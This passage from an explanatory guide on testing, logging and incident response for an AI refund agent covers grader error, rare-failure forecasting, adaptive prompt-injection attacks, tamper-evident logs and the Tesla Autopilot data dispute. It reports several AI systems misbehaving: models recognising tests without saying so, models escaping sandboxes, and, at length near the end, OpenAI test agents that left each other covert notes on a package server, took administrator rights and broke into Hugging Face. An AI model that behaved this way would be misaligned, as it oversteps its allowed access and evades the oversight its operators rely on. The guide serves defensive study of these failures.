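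If the grader had flagged only 2 per cent of the transcripts, the formula would give a negative failure rate, because the grader's usual rate of false alarms would produce more flags than that. The shop should then read the flagged transcripts, since there would be only 20.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested when the correction breaks down. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.87 for the shop's grader but approaches zero for a grader that does little better than guess, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. A second problem arises when a team reuses a grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured on one model's answers, for another model. When Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions with Mistral Large as the grader, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's.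 Sharing the measurements between models could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

The shop would risk this mistake if it measured the grader on the old version of the agent and then used the grader to compare the old version with the new one. It should label a fresh sample of transcripts from the new version. It doesn't need a grader for wrong payments, because the test plan relies on the ledger for those.

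### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The first three results concern how often known types of failure happen, while the fourth can help estimate how likely it is that a type nobody has seen will appear. Of the 400 failures, 12 were the only example of their type, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 / 400, or 3 per cent.

To see why, take any one of the 400 failures out of the collection and ask whether its type appears among the other 399. For the 12 single examples it doesn't, and for the rest it does. Each failure in turn plays the part of "the next one", and 3 per cent of them would have been new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and it bears both their names. If *N* is the number of failures and *N*₁ the number of types seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate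 is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

If the testers provoke another 100 failures, the shop should expect about three to be of types it hasn't seen before. It can't tell whether those would be as minor as a rude reply or as serious as an unlimited refund, or how many unfamiliar types remain.

The estimate holds only under the same test conditions. A new group of testers, an added tool or a different language brings in failures that the first 400 can't represent, and real fraudsters change the conditions by definition. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. If the analyst files every wrong payment under "wrong payment", hardly any type will occur only once and the estimate will be close to zero. Splitting the same failures by cause might produce 40 single examples and an estimate of 10 per cent. The shop should set its categories before counting,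 based on which failures would need different repairs.

Repetition also distorts the estimate. If one tester produced 200 of the 400 failures by repeating the same trick, leaving those out raises the estimate to 12 / 200, or 6 per cent. This is a realistic concern, given the earlier finding that testers with little time return to an easy kind of failure.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

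The rule of three treats every clean test alike, although some messages may have come close to tricking the agent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes these differences into account. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the paper measures each message's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A message that fails when tried once may still work in one run out of 500.

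They then look at how much more dangerous the worst message becomes as the number of messages grows. Suppose the shop finds that the worst message in 100 tricks the agent 0.1 per cent of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1 per cent of the time. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, a fall of one third. Jones and colleagues found that this quantity tends to fall by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in messages. It would therefore reach about 3.1 for the worst message in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to success rates of 4.6 and 13 per cent. The shop receives 100,000 requests in ten days, so it could forecast that the worst of them would work about one time in eight, even though no message in its test worked more than one time in a hundred.

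In symbols, the forecast for the worst of *n* messages is

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *Q*(*n*) is that message's elicitation probability, and *C* and *b* come from the test data. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten most dangerous messages in the test set. The formula follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar outliers, if the tail of the distribution has a suitable shape.

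In the main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for help in making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specified harmful answer instead of generating and grading many answers.

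Forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time across all settings, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a launch.

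Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic trial, in which they generated at least 100 answers to each request. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but they aren't accurate enough to use in a budget.

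The experiments also drew the larger sets of requests from the same source as the test sets, and the simulated attackers didn't adjust to the model's answers. The forecasts didn't go beyond about a thousandfold increase, while large AI services receive billions of requests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and tested Anthropic's models. For the refund shop, the method best suits honest customers' messages, because last year's resemble next month's. The shop would need to rerun each test message at least a hundred times, then continue with only the most dangerous ones to save money.

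### Attackers who adapt

These estimates describe the messages in the test, and a fraudster will write new ones once he knows what the agent resists. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured how much difference this makes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. The two institutes then developed attacks specifically for the new model, using some of the simulated office tasks, and tested them on others. The success rate rose to 81 per cent, and the new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings.

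The agent was the same in both tests. The first figure alone would have made it look fairly secure, so readers should check the date of the attacks and whether the testers could change them after seeing the defence. A high score against an old public collection of attacks may show little more than that the developer has dealt with those attacks.

Testing one message at a time misses another kind of adaptation, in which a user gradually changes the subject or keeps rephrasing a request. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. The refund shop has already addressed part of this problem by counting a whole conversation as one attempt. It should also give its testers some unplanned time to try to get around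 each new safeguard.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

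In a test described in the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, but some of the fall might come from it suspecting a trap more often, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

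Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic reports significantly more remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

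Even if an agent recognises that it is being tested, its error rate on ordinary requests is still fairly reliable, because recognising the test won't help an agent that can't read American dates. Test results are less reliable for failures of conduct, such as bypassing an approval rule, which the agent might commit only when it thinks the payment is real.

The sandbox can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Invented customers with example.com addresses protect outsiders, which is their purpose in the containment checklist, but they also look invented. The shop could instead use addresses at ordinary-looking domains it owns and keep outgoing mail blocked. It could also mix the attacks with copies of old requests, with the personal details removed. If the agent handles these copies differently from similar live requests after the launch, the shop has reason to doubt its other test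 results.

### Products that change after the test

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and the next version came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the new version's safeguards blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing. Anthropic considers them as robust as before, but a customer who had tested a product built on the old version couldn't know that from its own results.

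Safeguards may change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which the company plans to keep while it works to reduce false alarms. The card also reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so those results don't measure the finished service.

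A newer model can also be less safe in some respects. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of planted instructions in the card, but the card warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. An upgrade could therefore lower the shop's average attack success rate while allowing some attacks that used to fail.

If all the shop's 500 fixed attempts fail when staff rerun them after a change, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.6 per cent. After a change to the model, the shop also needs a few days of open-ended testing and a fresh check of the grader. Until these are finished, it can stay on the old version if the developer still offers it. Otherwise, it can lower the £200 threshold above which staff must approve a refund.

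## Keeping records that a later investigation can use

Some errors will get past the tests and the safeguards, and the shop can investigate them only if it has kept the right records. Suppose the agent refuses a customer a refund for a coat on 20 April. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and the order record gives the purchase date as 03/04. If the log says only "refused, outside the return period", at least three explanations fit:

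- the order system sent the agent a different date, so the shop has to repair that system;
- the agent was still using old instructions that allowed 14 days, which would rule out a coat bought on 3 April;
- the agent read 03/04 as 4 March, 47 days earlier, and is probably refusing other customers for the same reason.

### What to store for one decision

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent's error: logs of everything that goes into and out of the agent, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Infosecurity Magazine adds the permissions and approvals that applied when the agent acted. The following list shows the records needed for one refund decision.

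| Record | Question it helps to answer | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model made the decision? | Whether a rerun uses the same model or a later one |
| Instructions in force, and the version of the software around the model | What had the shop told the agent to do? | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one |
| Full input, including every retrieved document | What information did the agent have? | Whether the date was wrong or the agent misread it |
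| Reasoning text and final answer | How did the agent justify the decision? | At which step the mistake first appears |
| Tool calls, results and error messages | What did the agent try to do, and what came back? | Whether the agent ignored the order record or never received it |
| Permissions at that moment | Why could the payment go through? | Whether a limit failed or nobody had set one |
| Human approvals, with what the reviewer saw | Who agreed, and on what information? | Whether the reviewer overlooked a warning or never got one |
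| Clock time of each action | In what order did things happen? | Whether the agent checked the order before or after the first payment |

The software around the model assembles the full input from the instructions, the customer's message and any documents it retrieves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this input usually disappears when the request ends unless something logs it. The shop needs to keep the text of the returns policy that the agent received, not just a link, because the page may have changed by the time anyone checks it.

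Tool errors should be recorded just as carefully. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from reading the order history. Without the error message, the model would seem careless. They also recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. In the shop, that would show whether the order still appeared as unpaid when the agent sent a second refund.

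The reasoning text is useful, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so permissions need a record that doesn't depend on the model. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate layer of software decide whether to allow each action and record why. In the shop, the payment service could store the amount, the version of the rule it applied and the staff member's approval code.

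Timestamps from different systems help only if the systems' clocks agree. Suppose the agent's log shows it reading the order at 14:05, and the payment service's log shows a refund at 14:02. The agent seems to have checked the order after the refund and missed it. But if the agent's clock runs five minutes fast, it read the order at 14:00, before the refund. The shop should synchronise the clocks and log how far apart they drift.

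Missing records can leave even a well-known flaw only partly explained. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the logs, the reasoning text and the record of changes to Copilot's defences to find the cause and assess the fix.

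### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using their models store complete logs for an initial period by default, and keep them longer if an incident needs further investigation. They suggest a longer initial period where errors are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or has access to accounts for making purchases. This would include an agent that pays refunds. They also want developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering its training data, training methods and surrounding software.

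They don't say how many days the initial period should last. They cite the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. If a customer complained on day 45, the developer would by default have deleted its copy, so the shop needs its own. The developer may also agree to store nothing by default for some approved customers. This protects their privacy but leaves the shop's logs as the only ones.

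The shop should decide how long to keep records based on how late its errors come to light. Most customers will notice a missing refund within weeks, but a flaw that affects a few people each month may take much longer to find. Anthropic, for example, did not discover until August 2026 that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. The shop might keep full transcripts for a year and the payment ledger for longer. Old versions of the instructions take up so little space that the shop has no reason to delete them.

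### Making records hard to alter

The first protection is to store the log where the agent can't change it. An agent that can edit its own log could corrupt it by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The shop can let the agent add entries but not change or delete them, and have the payment service write its own log. Then the shop can check what the agent reported against what the payment service recorded.

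This doesn't stop an employee with control of the storage. To make such tampering visible, engineers link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a piece of data, so that changing the data almost certainly changes the number. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

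The principle works with a toy rule that anyone can check by hand. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits, starting from a hash of 0. In this example, the agent pays £95 instead of £80, and an employee later changes the recorded 95 to 80 to hide the overpayment.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
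|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the order price | 80 | 0 × 7 + 80 = 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2. Agent pays a refund | 95 | 80 × 7 + 95 = 655 | 55 | 40 |
| 3. Agent closes case 31 | 31 | 55 × 7 + 31 = 416 | 16 | 11 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the stored 55 no longer matches the entry. If he replaces the 55 with 40, the third hash no longer matches. He can recalculate the whole chain, but then it ends in 11 instead of 16. The shop must therefore send the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody he can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the shop does this every hour, he can rewrite at most the past hour undetected.

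The toy rule is easy to cheat because changing the 95 to 195 also gives 55. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash. It can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged everything it should have.

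### Proving which model made the decision

The shop can store the model name that the developer's service returns with each answer, but it can't check that the name is accurate. Developers may also update a model without changing its name. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical financial assistant case, the regulator preserves the outputs and the reported version, then learns that the provider has since updated the model. Any tests the regulator runs now may be on a different version from the one that produced the outputs.

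Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool "model version attestation". They mean a timestamped link, which others can verify, between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration, retrieved data and technical setting that produced it. The developer could supply part of this by attaching a short signed statement to each answer, containing the time, the hashes of the request and the answer, and an identifier for the model version. The developer would sign with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could check who signed the statement and that nobody had altered it since. The shop would have to add the records of its own instructions and documents.

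A signature prevents the developer from later denying what it said, so a court or regulator can hold the developer to its statement. The statement could still be false, because the developer could lie or make a mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard attestation as a capability the field still lacks. Until developers offer it, the shop could send the model the same twenty test messages every morning and store the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest an unannounced update, but a small one would prove little because models vary their answers anyway.

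### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

The best-known model for such records is the flight data recorder on aircraft, which stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements in a case built to survive a crash. Rules specify what it must record, and after an accident a government investigator, rather than the airline, normally takes charge of it. Many cars have a simpler device, an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a collision. It records what the car did but usually not what its driving software detected.

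To fill this gap, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the machine's internal state. They call the recorder ethical because investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

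The idea needs some changes for a refund agent. A recorder that overwrites itself after 25 hours suits a crash, which everyone notices at once, but not a refund error that a customer reports six weeks later. The agent's internal state is also much harder to store than a robot's battery level or motor speed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that the model's internal activity may last for only part of a request, and that recovering it usually requires special equipment installed beforehand. In practice, the shop has to rely on the inputs, outputs and reasoning text.

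The most important feature to copy from aviation is independent custody of the records. If only the company holds them, it can lose them, and the people it harmed may not be able to prove that the records existed.

### A dispute over whether the data existed: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

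Electrek (2025), citing trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" with video, data from the car's internal network and event recorder data. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports testimony that this is standard practice for Teslas.

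The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the search that followed. When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla searched its index for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither, concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and told the plaintiffs so. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot that autumn, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the beginning.

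The plaintiffs nearly lost this last chance. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said switching it on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker who had spent years taking such computers apart, worked from a forensic copy instead.

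The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked the court either to decide the case in their favour or to treat the alleged defect as proven. Judge Beth Bloom refused in April 2025. She found too little evidence of intent and called Tesla's failure negligent. She noted that the plaintiffs now had the data, with three months left to prepare for trial. Tesla had to pay their costs for recovering and testing the data. Electrek's claim that Tesla "actively" withheld the evidence therefore goes further than the court's finding.

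The trial didn't fully clear up what had happened. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The law firm Singleton Schreiber relays a press account in which a Tesla manager said the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but that he didn't know how or why. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along.

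Once the data were available, the parties could argue about what they meant. An annotated video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. If the car held a speed of 62 mph (about 91 feet per second), those detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also claimed that separate log data showed the radar detecting the parked vehicle from over 350 feet, or almost four seconds away. They argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

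In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.5 million and the punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, at $200 million. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) discusses the punitive award alongside suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact". That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the missing data influenced the jury.

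Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was urging the appeals court to set it aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

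The evidence that settled whether Tesla had received the snapshot was in the car, outside Tesla's servers. The refund shop creates similar evidence when it sends its latest hash and entry count to an auditor, because it can't then plausibly deny that the entries existed. The shop should also be able to search for a decision in several ways, such as by order number, customer, payment reference and time. If one identifier is missing from the index, a search for it will find nothing even though the record is there.

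### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

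These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring;
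- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The Council attributes the delay to technical standards being late and to the late setup of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for AI in regulated products if product law already gives equal or better protection. This could affect Articles 12 and 19, but the provision doesn't mention Article 26. Machinery moves to its own set of rules, which must reflect the Act's logging requirements by August 2028.

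Annex III doesn't list clothing refunds, so the shop probably has no duty under these articles. Even for companies that do have a duty, the legal minimum may be too little. Article 12 requires logs to be useful for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, but it contains no general list as specific as the table for the refund decision. Deleting logs after six months might also have destroyed the evidence of the January break-in before Anthropic found it in August.

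### What records cost

Storage is cheap for an agent that mostly handles text. If the record of each decision takes up 200 kilobytes, 10,000 decisions a day come to 2 gigabytes, or 730 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 pence per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's records costs about £15 a month. If every customer sends a five-megabyte photograph, the cost rises to about £380 a month.

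Privacy is a more serious problem. Customers tell the agent their addresses and sometimes why they no longer need a maternity dress, and a thief who copies the log gets all of it. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting incident reports and keeping the complete logs for investigators. The shop can limit access further by storing customers' names separately from the transcripts.

Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so to keep personal data deletable, the shop can store each message elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The chain can still be verified after the message is deleted. The shop should add a long random number to each message before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the message. Otherwise someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

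Trade secrets are mainly a concern for the model developer, which won't want to hand over its model or the software around it. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure programmes under which investigators examine the system on the developer's premises or through a special connection. The developer can also give a regulator the hash of a file straight after an incident and reveal the file only if a court orders it to. The regulator can then use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

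Written records can also be used against the company that keeps them, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough documentation. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the incident response company LevelBlue says she has seen companies record that they needed a safeguard and then fail to introduce it, which hurt them with both regulators and insurers. She advises a company to write down why it is postponing the safeguard, what protects it in the meantime and when it will reconsider. This is sound advice, although it won't help a company whose reasons were bad.

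The worst outcome is to pay for logging and discover after an incident that it never worked. Wityak says companies have repeatedly taken three days to tell her team that they couldn't find their logs or had never stored them. Some wrongly believed they had logged certain events. She earns her living from such incidents and gives no figures, so her account can't show how common the problem is.

A company can easily test its logs. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one important action that an agent took last week and explaining it using only existing records. In the shop, a staff member who wasn't involved in the refund could try this once a month, starting with only a customer's name and an approximate date. If she can't tell which instructions applied or what the order record showed, the shop can fix its logging before it needs the records for an investigation.

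## Detecting an incident, stopping the system and preserving evidence

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday the shop's monitoring software reports that the agent has paid out £16,000 in the past hour, £6,000 more than usual. A fraudster may have found a trick and shared it, or a flaw may be overpaying everyone. Last week's sale may also have produced more returns. The employee on duty has five things to do, probably before she knows which explanation is right:

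1. notice the signal, and write down when it came and who saw it;
2. decide whether to treat it as an incident;
3. stop the agent or restrict what it can do;
4. preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first;
5. warn the people whom the error has harmed or may still harm.

These steps can conflict. Switching off the computer that runs the agent stops the payments but erases the computer's memory. Leaving it on to watch what the agent does next may cost another £6,000 an hour.

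### Deciding whether an alert is an incident

In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor distinguishes between accidents, security incidents in which the AI system is the target, and deliberate misuse. Saturday's payments could be an accident if the agent is misreading prices, a security incident if somebody planted an instruction in a courier's note, or misuse if customers are lying about returns. The employee can't tell which at two o'clock, but she can decide whether to pause the agent while she finds out.

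Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong, *L* the amount the shop loses in an hour if it is, and *C* the cost of an hour's pause, which the shop pays either way. A pause is worth it if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Pausing the agent for an hour delays about 417 refund requests. If that delay costs the shop £300 and a real fault costs £6,000, she should pause the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. An alert that is wrong nine times in ten still justifies a pause, because it means a 10 per cent chance of a fault. If the bank holds each payment for 24 hours and the shop can recall most of them, the loss from a fault, *L*, is much smaller and she can investigate before pausing the agent.

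*L* is hardest to estimate when nobody anticipated the error, because the alert may show only part of the damage. For example, a flaw that overpays customers might also be sending them each other's addresses.

### The signals around the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before and after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It describes these chances in a technical report published that August. The report is OpenAI's own account, but the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately.

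The agents that broke in were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI's staff did | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left each other notes on the package server, and some reached the internet against the rules | An internal team noticed both around 26 May | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the notes in early July |
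| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for ways to connect to other machines | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before |
| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' heavy use | Responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials | The significance of the messages |
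| 7 July | None | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Agents could still reach the internet, and did so early on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | The whole intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Its agents were the intruders |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server | Responders began stopping ExploitGym | The connection with Hugging Face |
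| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them | |

In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked other agents to upload a missing file. The request itself was harmless, but it showed that agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through the server. The unauthorised internet access showed that the isolation was also failing in another way. The team that noticed this in May had good reason to report it. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told.

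The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion, because it came two weeks before and responders understood much of what they saw. The agents were exchanging messages through a package server, which was a reason to stop the run whatever the purpose of the port sweep. The decision to continue is easier to understand in a hacking test, where a port sweep may look like part of the exercise. Over the following week, agents used their new rights to gain lasting control of the server and share credentials.

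By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen the messages, the team in May and the responders in June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or its significance. They therefore knew they had a compromised server to repair, but not that agents had been cooperating through it for weeks. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) and had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours later. They also removed a shared credential and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used.

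The repair partly worked, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming. Some of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so replacing the server did not remove what that model had learnt. Nobody can know whether better-informed leaders would have kept the tests suspended. OpenAI acknowledges, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

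Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to discover its link to the intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only to find out whether the intruder had taken OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server, which suggested that the intrusion came from OpenAI. The two companies connected their evidence on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

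OpenAI's alert on 19 July was partly due to luck. Agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and those attacks set off the alert, although they played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without them, OpenAI might have learnt of the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced the server's name.

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and took control of an underlying machine. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

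OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the chain of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which didn't happen on 27 June.

OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline for resolving severe alerts addresses that problem more directly. On 27 June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show the alert was false. The rule depends on people answering alerts, because in August OpenAI was still building the software to end a test when nobody responds.

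### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

The shop has several ways to stop its agent, and the most drastic ones destroy the most evidence.

| Action | What it stops | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's permission to pay | New payments | Very little, if the shop notes the time |
| Send new requests to staff instead | New decisions, but not those in progress | Very little |
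| Suspend the computer and copy its memory | Everything on that computer | Data in transit to other services |
| Switch the computer off | Everything on that computer | Anything stored only in memory |
| Wipe and rebuild it | Also removes anything an intruder left there | Everything that nobody copied first |

The employee should normally start by withdrawing the agent's permission, which takes seconds, stops the loss and leaves the rest of the system available for investigators. If the agent is also sending out customers' addresses, she has to block its email as well. If she can't tell what else it is doing, she should suspend the whole computer, even if some evidence is lost, because people outside the shop shouldn't be harmed for the sake of a better investigation.

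Stopping an agent doesn't remove the access it has created. At 16:48 UTC on 19 July, an agent at OpenAI created an administrator account. Responders deleted it more than eight hours later, long after they had begun stopping the tests. They removed 22 such accounts in total and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the experimental model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A shop with one agent is less likely to lose track of it, but should still keep a list of every place the agent runs and every credential it holds.

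Responders made the link to Hugging Face using preserved files. The agents had stored these files in somebody else's account on an outside service, and OpenAI arranged to preserve them as well as remove them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials. If responders had deleted everything, they would have needed other evidence to make the link.

However, leaving the evidence where it is can be dangerous. In a later test, agents used material that earlier agents had left on the package server to regain administrator access to it. Responders should therefore make a copy that agents can't reach, calculate its hash, and then clear the original. OpenAI did much the same with the experimental model. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, where investigators can still study them. It also removed the copies that researchers had been using, and by 25 July it had stopped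 all work with the model.

### Which evidence disappears first

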